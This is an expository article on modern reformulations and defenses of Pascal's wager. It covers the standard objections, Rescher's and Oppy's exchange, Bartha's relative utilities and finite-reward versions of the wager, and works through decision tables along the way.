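# Modern Reformulations and Defenses of Pascal's Wager

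## Pascal's argument, the main objections and Rescher's defense

Pascal's wager is an argument for taking up religious belief on practical grounds. Blaise Pascal (1623–1662), the French mathematician and early theorist of probability, left it among the unfinished notes that his editors published after his death as the *Pensées*. Pascal asked what a person who cannot tell whether God exists ought to do, whereas Anselm and Aquinas had offered proofs that God exists. If God exists, believers gain endless happiness, and if not, they have lost only something finite. Even a slim chance that God exists therefore makes religion the better bet.

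The idea was not wholly new. James Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory* (2018), finds close parallels in the Jesuit Antoine Sirmond in 1637 and the English theologian William Chillingworth in 1638. Pascal himself turned the comparison into something like a calculation. The philosopher Ian Hacking has called the result the first well-understood contribution to decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty.

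Decision theorists have since found faults in the calculation, and from the 1980s on several philosophers have tried to repair the argument. Nicholas Rescher defended it for a limited audience. Paul Bartha changed how value is measured so that the reward could stay infinite. Others made the reward very large but finite, and Jeff Jordan based his case on the benefits of belief in this life. The main question is whether the objections to the original also apply to the versions with finite stakes.

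### Expected utility and the standard wager

Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. An act's expected utility is the sum of its utilities in each possible state of the world, each multiplied by that state's probability. *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, by Alan Hájek and Elizabeth Jackson, illustrates this with an optional bet on a fair coin that pays $10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. For a person who cares only about the money and values every dollar equally, taking the bet has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5. Declining has an expected utility of 0, so under expected utility theory, taking the bet is the right choice, even for the half of bettors who will lose a dollar.

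Pascal's argument has the same form, with God's existence in place of the coin. What follows is the standard wager, as Hájek gives it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Pascal's Wager*:

| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The symbol ∞ stands for the utility of salvation, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite numbers of any size. The standard table keeps f₂ finite, following Pascal's remark that God's justice to the outcast is less vast than his mercy to the elect. Some commentators would enter −∞ instead, because they hold that unbelievers face damnation. Wagering for God means taking steps meant to lead to belief. Pascal knew that nobody can believe at will, so he advised his imagined doubter to take holy water and have masses said, as earlier doubters had done.

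The argument has three premises:

1. The utilities are those in the table.
2. Rationality requires a positive probability for God's existence, and one that is not infinitesimal (above zero but smaller than every positive real number).
3. Rationality requires the act with the highest expected utility, when there is one.

The calculation needs two rules for infinity: adding a finite number to ∞ leaves ∞, and so does multiplying ∞ by a positive real number. Hence:

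Wager for God: (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f₁) = ∞

Wager against God: (p × f₂) + ((1 − p) × f₃) = a finite number

Rationality therefore requires wagering for God. The result is the same whether the probability that God exists is one half or one in a billion, so Pascal barely needs to discuss the evidence for God.

### Four objections

The table includes only one god. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way. The many-gods objection generalizes his remark, holding that the same reasoning supports belief in any rival god who offers an infinite reward. Such gods are easy to think up. James Cargile (1966) imagined, for every real number x, a god who prefers contemplating x to any other activity. The most troublesome rival is a deviant god, who rewards unbelievers and denies the reward to believers. Craig Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (2018) includes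 one in a table with a Christian and a Muslim god. Under the rules for ∞, unbelief then also has infinite expected utility, however improbable the deviant god is.

Antony Duff (1986) and Hájek (2003) also objected to the argument's arithmetic. A person could use a mixed strategy, which leaves the decision to chance, by tossing a coin and wagering for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility is ½ × ∞ plus half of a finite value, which is still ∞. The result is the same if the person wagers only on winning a lottery with one chance in a million. Hájek argues that even going out for a hamburger has infinite expected utility, as long as there is some chance of ending up a believer anyway. Wagering for God therefore ties with almost everything else a person might do, and the conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are granted. Bradley Monton replied in 2011 that a person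 whose coin lands tails has the same reason to toss again, and that heads will come up eventually. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robertson answered him with a series of dice, the first with four sides, the next with nine, then sixteen and so on. Someone who rolls each die once, and wagers for God only when a particular number comes up, has only an even chance of ever doing so.

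An infinite utility also conflicts with the theory behind the third premise. The classical formulations of expected utility theory include a continuity axiom: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If A is salvation, B is $1 and C is $0, the axiom requires some gamble between salvation and $0 to be worth exactly $1. No such gamble exists, because any positive chance of salvation makes the gamble worth more than any sum of money, and with no chance of salvation it is worth $0. Hájek has argued that rational preferences need not obey the axiom, as he mentions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, but a defender who gives it up can no longer rely on the orthodox theory.

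Other critics reject the second premise. For a strict atheist p is zero, and by the usual convention 0 × ∞ = 0, so the infinite reward adds nothing to the expected utility of wagering for God. The choice then depends on whether f₁, the value of an earthly life with religion, exceeds f₃, the value of one without it. The standard wager does not assume that it does, though Pascal did add that believers gain in this life too. An infinitesimal probability can also defeat the argument. If ∞ is a number that one can divide by, a person might set p at 1/∞. The expected utility of wagering for God is then roughly 1 + f₁, which need not exceed f₃. Whether one may also round a very small real probability down to zero is a separate dispute.

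### Rescher's limited audience

Nicholas Rescher's *Pascal's Wager* (1985) leaves the calculation as it is and asks whom Pascal wrote it for. Graham Oppy, an opponent, gives the fullest account of this defense in *On Rescher on Pascal's Wager* (1991). Rescher begins with Pascal's sceptical view that theoretical reason, which weighs evidence and proofs, is "utterly impotent" to settle whether God exists. People must still live one way or the other, so they must decide by practical reason, which weighs the consequences of acts. Cornel West's *Review of Nicholas Rescher, Pascal's Wager* (1986) describes this as a shift from demonstrating facts about God to justifying trust and hope in him, and quotes Rescher's remark that "despair brings no benefits and hope exacts few penalties."

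Rescher admits that the argument will leave many people unmoved. Oppy lists six kinds from the book. Convinced atheists set the probability of God's existence at zero. Thoroughgoing hedonists give future benefits no weight. Some unbelievers trust that God, if he exists, will forgive everyone, so they expect the reward anyway. Radical sceptics think that neither knowledge nor reasonable conviction is possible, while other sceptics decline to make self-interested calculations about such a matter. Theists outside Christianity (Rescher's example is the Zoroastrians) have quite different ideas about what belief will bring.

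Rescher sees none of this as a defect, because he thinks philosophers have mistaken the argument's purpose by judging it as an attempt to persuade every rational person. He says Pascal was writing for the "man of the world", the kind of self-centered freethinker Pascal had mixed with before his conversion. West describes the same reader as a nominal Christian who has drifted. This reader already regards the Christian God as a real possibility, holds conventional views about what that God promises, and habitually calculates his own advantage. Pascal only has to show him what follows from his own opinions. The argument need not persuade anyone else, just as an argument that smokers should quit need not persuade non-smokers.

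This reading of Pascal has good support. Franklin (1998), in *Two caricatures, I*, points out that the editors of the first edition of the *Pensées* added a note that the chapter addresses "only a certain kind of person". According to the note, Pascal claimed only to show such people that, by their own principles, they should judge that belief is to their advantage.

Limiting the argument's audience also helps answer two objections. It excludes readers who set p at zero, and readers who take only the Christian God seriously have no rival gods to put in their tables.

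West himself objects that Rescher and Pascal both treat the evidence as leaving the question open. He thinks the problem of evil makes God's existence improbable, though not impossible. This hardly affects the calculation, which works with any positive real probability. It matters more to Rescher's account of why practical reason is needed, since West thinks theoretical reason already gives an answer, though not a conclusive one.

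### Oppy's reply

Oppy first points out that Rescher writes throughout the book as if every probability above zero were large enough for the argument, which overlooks infinitesimals. Rescher could answer by adding a seventh kind of person to his list, the cautious sceptic who will not assign a probability higher than an infinitesimal. Oppy considers this answer and says it does not rescue the defense.

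His reason is that a consistency argument shows that some belief must change, but not which one. Suppose someone thinks that morality has no objective foundation without God, that morality does have an objective foundation, and that it is quite unclear whether God exists. The first two beliefs together entail that God exists, but it does not follow that this person has a good reason to believe in God. The person may have strong grounds for the doubt about God and weak grounds for the views about morality, in which case it is sensible to give up one of those views.

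The man of the world is in the same position. In Oppy's reconstruction he has to accept five things:

- betting on God brings an infinite return if God exists;
- the probability that God exists is finite, meaning neither zero nor infinitesimal;
- the only two possibilities are the Christian God and no god at all;
- one should always maximize expected utility;
- theoretical considerations cannot decide the question.

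When Pascal shows someone who holds the five assumptions that they commit him to religion, he may start going to mass, or he may begin to doubt the third assumption. Rescher has shown at most that a person who keeps all five must accept the conclusion, and any valid argument for belief in God does as much for people who accept its premises. To call the wager a good argument, Rescher would have to show that keeping the assumptions is reasonable. Oppy is scathing about settling for less, writing that if the aim is only to get very stupid people to believe in God, stories about hellfire would probably do it more easily.

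Oppy then argues that this audience cannot reasonably keep the assumptions, because someone who thinks reason can't settle anything about God has no ground for allowing only two possibilities. He describes infinite series of others. For each natural number n, there might be a god who rewards all and only those who live for exactly n years, a god who rewards only the first n people to die, or a god who rewards everyone except those n people. There might also be n gods who reward all and only those who believe that there are n gods. Someone who thinks reason can't settle such questions cannot use it to rank the Christian God above these. Nor can a person give every god in an infinite series the same positive real probability, however small, because the total for enough of them would exceed 1. Oppy concludes that each should get no more than an infinitesimal probability, in which case the calculation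 no longer guarantees Pascal's result.

The last step is weaker than it looks, because having no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another is different from having a reason to treat them all as equally likely. Oppy makes much the same point in a later paper, *Pascal's Wager Is a Possible Bet (But Not a Very Good One)*, where he considers what would follow if theoretical reason had nothing to contribute. It would then give us no probability for God's existence, and no reason to spread probability equally among the hypotheses. This doesn't help Rescher, because he can't calculate an expected utility without a value for p. He needs reason to be too weak to decide whether God exists but strong enough to rule out all the other gods, and he doesn't explain to the man of the world how it could be both.

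Oppy wrote the later paper to answer Harmon Holcomb, who had accused him of measuring a practical decision against speculative gods that neither believers nor unbelievers take seriously. Oppy concedes there that his criticism of Rescher had leaned toward holding theists to purely logical standards. He still thinks the objection succeeds against an argument meant to convert atheists and agnostics, because they typically see little or no more reason to believe in the Christian God than in the alternatives.

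### Which gods were live options in 1660?

Franklin defends Rescher against the objection about invented gods. He observes that engineers who plan for accidents at a nuclear power plant work with the risks they have some reason to expect, and that courts set aside fanciful possibilities when they ask whether guilt is beyond reasonable doubt. He thinks the choice of a religion deserves the same seriousness, so the probabilities in the table should be ones that an actual person holds, based on the evidence available to that person. He gives Oppy's n deities a probability of zero and leaves them out of the table because nobody has offered even a halfway reasonable argument for them. In his 1998 paper, Franklin called Catholicism and atheism a fair picture of the choices before a Parisian man of the world in 1660.

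In *Pascal's Wager about God*, his article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Saka disputes the history and names both Rescher and Franklin. The French had known about Islam since the Crusades. They had learned about Greek and Roman paganism during the Renaissance, about the religions of the Americas from the voyages of the sixteenth century, and about Protestantism from their own civil wars. Saka thinks that anyone who says educated people were right to dismiss all of these without examining them is endorsing prejudice.

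Franklin could answer that people can hear of a religion without giving it any credence, and this may be true of Parisian freethinkers. But he requires the probabilities to be informed, and he sets a very low bar for a positive one. He says a modern atheist should rise above zero merely on learning that intelligent people still debate the arguments for God. By that standard, a Parisian who knew that Muslim scholars defended Islam should have given it a positive probability too. Saka's position is therefore the stronger one, although his examples damage the argument less than they might seem to. Duncan's calculations show that if the decision table includes a Christian and a Muslim god but no deviant god, unbelief still has only a finite expected utility. The freethinker would have a reason to become religious but no guidance about which religion to choose.

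Franklin himself points to a more damaging rival than an imaginary god, one that existed within Catholicism. By 2018 he had changed his mind about whether Pascal stated the options fairly. Catholicism in 1660 came in two versions, that of the Jesuits and that of the Jansenists, the strict movement to which Pascal belonged. The Jesuits held that good works done with a good intention might be enough for salvation. If they were right, a person could wager against God and still receive the infinite reward. Pascal's readers knew this position well, in part because he had attacked it in his *Provincial Letters*. A man of the world who gave it any positive real probability would find that wagering for God and wagering against God both had infinite expected utility.

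*Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* (2020) defends the idea of a limited audience, arguing that some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, for ignoring every religion but one when they face the wager. On this view, a Jewish, a Christian and a Muslim Pascal would each have a sound argument for his own listeners. Diderot's imam would be right about his own congregation, and the wager would no longer give anyone a reason to prefer one religion to another. Franklin also draws a modest conclusion for present-day readers. His sample table for an educated Westerner gives materialist atheism a probability of 0.7, with smaller shares for the parents' sect, an amorphous spirituality, Advaita Vedanta (a school of Hindu philosophy) and Mormonism. He recommends that such a person seriously investigate religion.

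Rescher's restriction of the argument's audience does not answer the objections based on the coin toss and the continuity axiom. Rescher accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who say so explicitly. Yet a man of the world who meets all of Rescher's conditions, and has never considered any god but the Christian one, can still toss a coin to decide whether to believe and have the same infinite expected utility as a convert. The problem comes from the infinite utility in the first cell of the table, so solving it requires changing how the argument measures salvation.

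## Bartha's relative utilities: keeping the reward infinite

### Hájek's dilemma

Pascal's argument needs the utility of salvation to meet two conditions. First, adding a finite good to it must make no difference, because he thought nothing could be better than salvation, and he remarks in the *Pensées* that unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it. Second, a half chance of salvation must be worth less than certain salvation. Otherwise, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God would be as good as wagering for God. The symbol ∞ meets only the first condition. In 2003 Alan Hájek turned this into a dilemma for anyone who wants to repair the argument. If multiplying salvation's utility by a probability leaves it unchanged, the argument is invalid. If multiplying changes it, as in the repairs he examined, something better than salvation is conceivable.

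One of those repairs uses John Conway's surreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that obey ordinary arithmetic. If the utility of salvation is one of these infinite numbers, ω, and the probability of God is 0.1, then wagering for God is worth 0.1ω plus a finite amount, while the coin toss is worth only 0.05ω plus a finite amount. But ω + 1 is greater than ω, and 2ω is greater still.

Another repair gives each outcome two numbers, one for earthly goods and one for heavenly goods, and uses the earthly number only to break ties. Salvation has a heavenly value of 1 and everything else has 0, so wagering for God scores 0.1 on the heavenly scale and the coin toss scores 0.05. Hájek asks why there should be only two kinds of good. A third kind, ranked above the heavenly, would outrank salvation just as salvation outranks any earthly good.

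Some philosophers think this asks too much of salvation. Hájek and Jackson mention Michael Rota's suggestion that salvation might be the best thing possible for humans as they are, and Sylvia Wenmackers's point that a larger number on the utility scale need not correspond to any reward. Jackson and Rogers (2019), in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, would give up the claim that salvation is unsurpassable. They imagine two equally happy heavens, one available with probability 0.999999 and the other with 0.000001, with annihilation as the alternative in both cases. One should plainly prefer the first. Hájek (2003) pointed out that if God could have made creatures with a greater capacity for happiness, salvation would not be the greatest thing possible. Jackson and Rogers answer that this is a problem for Pascal's theology, but they are more interested in whether the wager works.

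George Schlesinger had proposed a simpler remedy in 1994. He argued that when two acts offer the same infinite prize, one should choose the act more likely to win it. His rule makes the argument valid, but it looked ad hoc. Expected utilities are supposed to represent a person's preferences, so two acts with the same expected utility should be equally good. If a rule ranks one above the other, expected utilities no longer represent those preferences, and it is unclear why anyone should maximize them.

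According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenny Easwaran and Bradley Monton tried to show that the coin-tosser ends up wagering for God anyway. They answered Robertson's series of dice by proving that someone who rolls at uncountably many moments will, with probability 1, wager for God at one of them. They admit that nobody could make so many rolls, but think people should do now what an idealized version of themselves would eventually do.

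### Measuring by ratios

Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, gives Schlesinger's rule the foundation it lacked. He starts from a familiar fact about ordinary utilities, which is that their zero and their unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. Ratios of differences don't depend on either choice. Bartha therefore works with relative utility, which is how good A is compared with B when one measures both from a base-point Z:

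U(A, B; Z) = (u(A) − u(Z)) / (u(B) − u(Z))

Z cannot rank above A or B. For someone who values every dollar equally, $30 has a relative utility of 3 compared with $10 if Z is $0, and of 5 if Z is $5.

These ratios also describe choices between gambles. If A is three times as good as B, measured from Z, then B is as good as a one-in-three chance of A with Z as the fallback. Bartha uses this connection to define relative utility without first assuming any utilities. Suppose B ranks between Z and A, and consider gambles that yield A with probability k and Z otherwise. As k rises from 0 to 1, the gamble improves from as bad as Z to as good as A, and it overtakes B at some threshold α. The relative utility of A to B is 1/α, and that of B to A is α.

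A threshold of zero makes the relative utility of A infinite:

U(A, B; Z) = ∞ if and only if, for every p with 0 < p ≤ 1, a gamble that yields A with probability p and Z otherwise is at least as good as B.

The condition describes a person who would give up B for any chance of A, however slight, and it involves no infinite quantities. Someone who would give up $1 for any chance of salvation violates the continuity axiom, but Bartha only needs a threshold to exist, and one still does.

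He can also keep the rest of the classical theory. Its other axioms require that a person can rank all outcomes consistently, that substituting a better prize improves a gamble, that raising the chance of the better prize also improves it, and that a gamble over gambles is worth the same as a single gamble with the same overall probabilities. The standard wager violates the second and third of these as well as continuity. An even chance of salvation or $1 ought to be better than an even chance of salvation or $0, and a 90% chance of salvation ought to be better than a 10% chance, yet all four gambles have infinite utility.

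Bartha proves that whenever preferences satisfy the four axioms, exactly one relative utility function represents them, whether or not they satisfy continuity. It has the property that made expected utility useful in the first place:

U([A with probability p, otherwise A′], B; Z) = p × U(A, B; Z) + (1 − p) × U(A′, B; Z)

The relative utility of a gamble is thus the probability-weighted average of the relative utilities of its outcomes. Schlesinger's rule is the axiom about better chances, applied to an infinite prize.

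### The wager recalculated

To use relative utilities in a decision, one has to choose something to compare the outcomes with. Bartha's slogan is "maximize expected utility relative to the best outcome", and in the wager that outcome is salvation. Salvation has a utility of 1 relative to itself. Every earthly outcome has a utility of 0 relative to salvation, provided the person would trade it for any chance of being saved. With God's probability at 0.1, the table becomes:

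| | God exists (0.1) | God does not exist (0.9) | Expected relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Toss a coin to decide | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Wager against God | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wagering for God now beats the coin toss and every other mixed strategy. If we measured everything against a happy secular life instead, salvation would again be worth ∞ and the tie would return. Bartha shows that this second comparison is only less informative. An act that does best relative to the best outcome also does at least as well as any other act relative to every other outcome, but the reverse does not always hold.

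Howard Sobel objected in 1996 that a similar table misrepresents how worldly goods compare with one another, and the zeros here may likewise seem to treat a happy life and a miserable one as equally good. Bartha answers that we can compare worldly goods by taking one of them as the standard, which restores the ordinary finite ratios.

In this table an act's score is simply the probability that it leads to salvation. The same holds when there are two gods who each reward only their own followers:

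| | God A exists (0.02) | God B exists (0.01) | Neither exists (0.97) | Expected relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Wager for B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Wager against both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wagering on the more probable god is the better choice, even if the probabilities are two in a billion and one in a billion. Pascal no longer has to insist that every rival god has a probability of zero. If the two gods were equally probable, wagering on either would be equally good, and still better than unbelief.

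The method also deals with the rivalry between Jesuits and Jansenists. Suppose a Parisian freethinker gives the Jansenist account of salvation a probability of 0.06 and the Jesuit account 0.04. If he wagers for God, he is saved on either account, for a score of 0.1. If he relies on well-meant good works without belief, he is saved only on the Jesuit account, for a score of 0.04. Under the standard wager, the two choices tie.

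Deviant gods are harder to deal with. Add one with a probability of 0.03 to the table above, and unbelief gets the highest score, 0.03. Ten different deviant gods at 0.003 each would have the same effect, because an act's score is the sum of the probabilities of the gods who would reward it. Bartha accepts that some people's probabilities justify atheism, and doesn't think this should trouble a defender of the wager whose own probabilities favor God. But the original argument was supposed to work for any positive probability that God exists. A defender of Bartha's version needs a reason to think that the gods who reward belief are more probable, taken together, than the gods who reward unbelief.

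### Better heavens and worse hells

So far all the heavens have been equally good. Bartha imagines one god, Argle, who offers an endless life of finite happiness at every moment, and another, Bargle, who offers infinite happiness at every moment. He suggests that, with an ordinary earthly life as the base-point, the two heavens should have a relative utility of 1, even though it seems natural to call Bargle's infinitely better. Otherwise one should give up a guaranteed place in Argle's heaven for the faintest chance of Bargle's, with an ordinary mortal life as the likely result, and Bartha would not make that trade. He calls the general principle the Parallax Postulate, after the way distant stars seem fixed in relation to one another as the earth moves. Under this principle, the more probable god is again the better choice.

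The answer may differ for an angel who already enjoys a modest immortality. The angel risks much less by gambling on Bargle, so for the angel the better heaven may well be infinitely better. Bartha treats the postulate as prudent advice and acknowledges that he has no argument for it. But anyone who rejects it and counts Bargle's heaven as infinitely better must wager for Bargle no matter how improbable he is, and then for any god who promises something infinitely better still.

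Jackson and Rogers guard against the same bidding war by assuming that nobody can experience infinite happiness at a single moment. A heaven lasts forever, but each day in it has a finite value. They compare two heavens by adding up the value of each over longer and longer periods and finding the ratio that the two totals approach. A heaven worth 100 units a day is a hundred times as good as one worth 1 unit a day, although both add up to infinity.

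In Jackson and Rogers's main example, Peter gives atheism a probability of 0.5, Christianity 0.01, and Islam, Hinduism and Mormonism 0.03 each. He also considers universalism, on which everyone is saved, and two views with long but finite afterlives. Over one year, atheism does best. Over 100 trillion years, Buddhism does best, because in this example it promises an afterlife of that length. In the limit, Islam does best, because Peter thinks it as probable as Hinduism or Mormonism but associates it with a hell twice as painful. Different probabilities would change which option does best. Jackson and Rogers want to show that an infinite afterlife deserves special attention, and they don't claim that Christianity has to come first.

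Hell causes more trouble for Bartha. The base-point must be no better than any other outcome in the table, so if damnation is possible, it becomes the base-point. Under the Parallax Postulate, an ordinary mortal life then counts as much as heaven, since Bartha assumes that nobody would risk hell to exchange one for the other. Suppose a harsh god, with probability 0.01, saves his own followers and damns everyone else, while a kind god, with probability 0.5, saves his followers and leaves everyone else with a finite life. Wagering for the harsh god scores 1 and wagering for the kind god scores 0.99, so the harsh god wins, as Bartha himself notes. Under his rule, this person should give up an even chance of heaven to avoid a one-in-a-hundred chance of hell, which is at least a good reason to doubt the postulate.

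### Has Bartha escaped the dilemma?

Half a chance of salvation now has half the utility of certain salvation, so Bartha avoids the first horn of the dilemma. On the second, he points out that his scale has no number above ∞ and that nothing in his tables outranks salvation. He anticipates the objection that there could be a reward with infinite utility relative to salvation, and another above that. He replies that relative utilities leave open whether such rewards exist. They assign salvation no particular value, so there is no next number up, and one can consistently hold that salvation is the best thing there is.

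This is a fair answer, but it gives his theory less of an advantage over surreal numbers than he suggests. Someone who assigns salvation a utility of ω can also hold, as Wenmackers does, that no reward corresponds to ω + 1. In either system, the claim that nothing is better than salvation has to come from theology. Hájek has since used Bartha's theory as one way of making the argument valid.

Bartha also objected that nobody had explained what surreal utilities mean or shown why one should maximize them. Later work has largely answered this objection. Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal’s Wager*, extended the classical theorem that derives expected utility from axioms about preference to the hyperreals, another number system with infinite members. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, proved a corresponding theorem for surreal utilities. In their theory,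 wagering outright beats any mixed strategy, but, as Hájek and Jackson note, it is no longer the right choice at every positive probability. An infinitesimal probability of 1/ω reduces a reward of ω to a finite expected utility. Bartha avoids this problem only by ruling out infinitesimal probabilities at the start.

He also limits his test to decisions with finitely many acts and states of the world, so it does not cover Oppy's infinite series of gods. In reply to the general worry, Jackson and Rogers argue that every decision leaves out endless possibilities, and that choosing a religion should be no different. That is reasonable when the omitted possibilities would hardly affect the result. In a table like Bartha's, though, each missing deviant god would have added its whole probability to the score for unbelief, so the choice of which gods to omit may determine which option wins.

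### Deliberating over many gods

In later work (2012, 2018), Bartha asks what happens if a person takes the wager and still has doubts. Wagering for God is meant to strengthen belief, so a person who does it should face the next decision with new probabilities. He models this process on replicator dynamics, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how successful types spread through a population. Wagers on gods that look more worthwhile in one round gain probability in the next. In the simplest version, each probability is multiplied by its score and the results are rescaled. Gods A and B above start at odds of 2 to 1, which become 4 to 1, then 16 to 1, then 256 to 1. Bartha argues that a set of probabilities is worth adopting only if it is an equilibrium, meaning that further deliberation would leave it unchanged.

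The model explains how someone might move from a slight preference for one god to a settled faith. It does less to show that the faith is reasonable, because A's probability rises without any new evidence for A. If a deviant god instead begins with the highest probability, the same process leads to settled unbelief.

Hájek raised a different problem about deliberation in 2024, which he and Jackson summarize. A person who is still thinking about the wager has some chance of ending up wagering for God, so under the standard wager, continuing to think also has infinite expected utility, and the person has no reason to stop. Some philosophers hold that people cannot rationally assign probabilities to their own acts while deciding between them. Hájek disagrees, but says that even if they were right, the problem would remain, because the expected utility of continuing to deliberate would be undefined,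 and ∞ is not greater than something undefined.

Relative utilities answer the original form of the problem. If God's probability is 0.1 and the person has an 80% chance of eventually wagering for God, wagering now scores 0.1 and further deliberation scores only 0.08. Relative utilities don't help if the probability of eventually wagering is undefined. But in that case the same difficulty would affect decisions in general. For example, nobody could show that taking an umbrella is better than continuing to think about whether to take it. The difficulty therefore gives no special reason to reject the wager.

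### The preference behind the infinite reward

The most serious limitation of Bartha's version, which he states himself, is that it assumes a preference that the usual version derives. In the usual presentation, salvation has infinite utility, and it follows that one should prefer a small chance of it to any earthly good. On Bartha's definition, to give salvation infinite utility is to prefer any chance of it to every earthly good. Bartha says that Pascal's task is therefore to make sense of his own preferences, and admits that the argument would have "no grip whatsoever" on someone who doesn't share them.

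This narrows the audience further than Rescher did. His man of the world had to take the Christian God seriously and calculate his own advantage. Bartha's reader must also be willing to give up everything good in this life for even a one-in-a-trillion chance of heaven. Bartha suggests that morality contains similar preferences, since many people think no ordinary benefit could justify any risk of an intolerable act such as murder. But people drive to the cinema knowing they might kill a pedestrian, which suggests that even their firmest priorities give way when the probability is small enough.

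Many believers who call heaven infinitely good might find, if offered such a trade, that they too would refuse it below some probability. This would not be a mistake under Bartha's theory, which also covers people whose preferences satisfy continuity. Someone who would give up an earthly life for a one-in-a-billion chance of salvation, but no smaller chance, values salvation at a billion times that life. For this person the reward is finite, and whether to wager depends on how probable God is.

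## Making the reward large but finite

### What a finite reward repairs

The simplest way to avoid the problems with ∞ is to give salvation a utility u that is very large but finite. William Chillingworth had already reasoned with large finite payoffs in 1638, and Hájek and Jackson count Byl, Jordan, Rota and Franklin among the recent defenders of the finite wager.

Suppose that unbelief is worth 1 if there is no god, and that every other outcome except salvation is worth 0:

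| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | u | 0 | pu |
| Wager against God | 0 | 1 | 1 − p |

If a secular life is worth 1 and p is the probability that God exists, wagering for God is the better choice when the value of salvation, u, exceeds (1 − p)/p. At a probability of 0.001, salvation must be worth more than 999 times as much as a secular life. This calculation is unfavorable to religion because it assigns no value to a devout life in a godless world. If such a life is worth 0.9, the believer risks only 0.1, and any reward above 99.9 is enough at the same probability.

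Now let u be 10,000. Wagering for God has an expected utility of 10, and unbelief has 0.999. Tossing a coin to decide gives the average of the two, about 5.5. This is strictly worse than wagering for God, as is every other mixed strategy. The continuity axiom also holds, because a one-in-10,000 chance of salvation, with an outcome worth 0 otherwise, is exactly as good as a secular life worth 1.

Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's wager revisited*, urged defenders of the wager to make the reward large but finite. He thinks that anyone who keeps the infinite reward needs a new reason to maximize expected utility, and that long-run averages don't provide one because a person makes this bet only once. He also doesn't want to rescue the infinite reward with hyperreal numbers. Judith Jarvis Thomson advised philosophers to be suspicious of views that would shock their grocer, and Jordan adds that they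 should also be suspicious of any wager their grocer couldn't use.

On Jordan's account, salvation has infinite utility because the afterlife never ends and no moment in it is less happy than the one before. A defender of the finite wager has to give up one of these claims, or hold that a human being can appreciate only a finite amount of happiness. An endless heaven can have a finite total value if its happiness declines. If the first century is worth 1 and each later century is worth 99.9% of the one before, the total is 1,000, just enough for someone who puts God's probability at 0.001. Jordan sees an advantage in the finite wager because it also suits a timeless heaven, which has no succession of moments to add up. But a reader who expects happiness that never ends or fades still faces an infinite reward and all its difficulties.

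### How many people a finite reward can reach

For any fixed u, some probabilities are too small for the argument to work. Hájek replies that this need not matter in practice, because the wager addresses actual people. There are only finitely many of them, so there is a smallest probability among the positive real ones they give to God's existence. A reward large enough for the person with that probability is large enough for the others. If the smallest probability is one in a trillion, a reward worth a trillion secular lives is enough. Readers who can't put an exact value on salvation may give a range, as long as the bottom of the range is high enough.

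This proves that some finite value would be large enough, but not that salvation is worth that much to the person choosing. Whoever presents the argument can't set that value, because utilities describe the chooser's own preferences. Someone who thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that God exists, and values salvation as much as a million secular lives, should remain an unbeliever by the same calculation.

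Jordan accepts that a finite reward will persuade fewer people than an infinite one. He expects it to persuade agnostics who think God's existence exactly as likely as not, and those who don't assign it a probability. Among atheists who give God some chance below one-half, he expects it to persuade the upper third and part of the middle third, but not the bottom third. He seems to concede more than he needs to about the many atheists in between. Someone who puts God's probability at 0.1 needs a reward of just over 9, and Jordan calls the reward enormous, though he never gives a figure.

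He may be too hopeful about the agnostics who assign no probability. They can't calculate an expected utility, so he offers them a dominance rule, which recommends an act that is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better. In the table above, wagering for God fails this test, because unbelief is better if there is no god. The rule helps only those who already think they would lose nothing by living a religious life.

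In *A Better Version of Pascal's Wager*, Michael Rota (2016) starts from a much higher probability. He argues that if a person reasonably gives Christianity a credence, or degree of belief, of at least one-half, it is rational for them to commit seriously to living a Christian life and irrational not to. As an article in Christianity Today puts it, a person who thinks Christianity more likely true than false but does not commit gives up a better-than-even chance of great benefits for a worse-than-even chance of minor ones.

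Rota thinks this greatly reduces what natural theology, the attempt to support religious claims by reason alone, has to show. Its arguments would only have to make Christianity as likely as not. That is still a demanding standard for such a detailed doctrine, and Franklin's educated Westerner, who gives materialist atheism a probability of 0.7, can give Christianity at most 0.3. So although Hájek's and Rota's versions both use a finite reward, they are arguments for quite different readers.

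### Rival gods at finite stakes

With an infinite reward, a deviant god of any probability produced a tie. With a finite one, the probabilities count. Let p be the probability of a god who rewards belief and q the probability of a deviant god whose reward is equally large:

| | God who rewards belief (p) | Deviant god (q) | No god (1 − p − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | u | 0 | 0 |
| Wager against God | 0 | u | 1 |

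Belief has an expected utility of pu, and unbelief has qu + (1 − p − q). Belief therefore wins only if p exceeds q and u exceeds (1 − p − q)/(p − q). With p at 0.001, the reward needed depends on q as follows:

| Probability of the deviant god | Salvation must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 0.0001 | 1,110 |
| 0.0005 | 1,997 |
| 0.0009 | 9,981 |
| 0.00099 | 99,801 |
| 0.001 or more | No reward is enough |

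As u grows, the second condition matters less and less, leaving Bartha's test of whether the gods who reward belief are more probable than the deviant ones. A better heaven doesn't strengthen the case for belief for someone who thinks the deviant god is at least as likely, because the deviant god's heaven gets better too.

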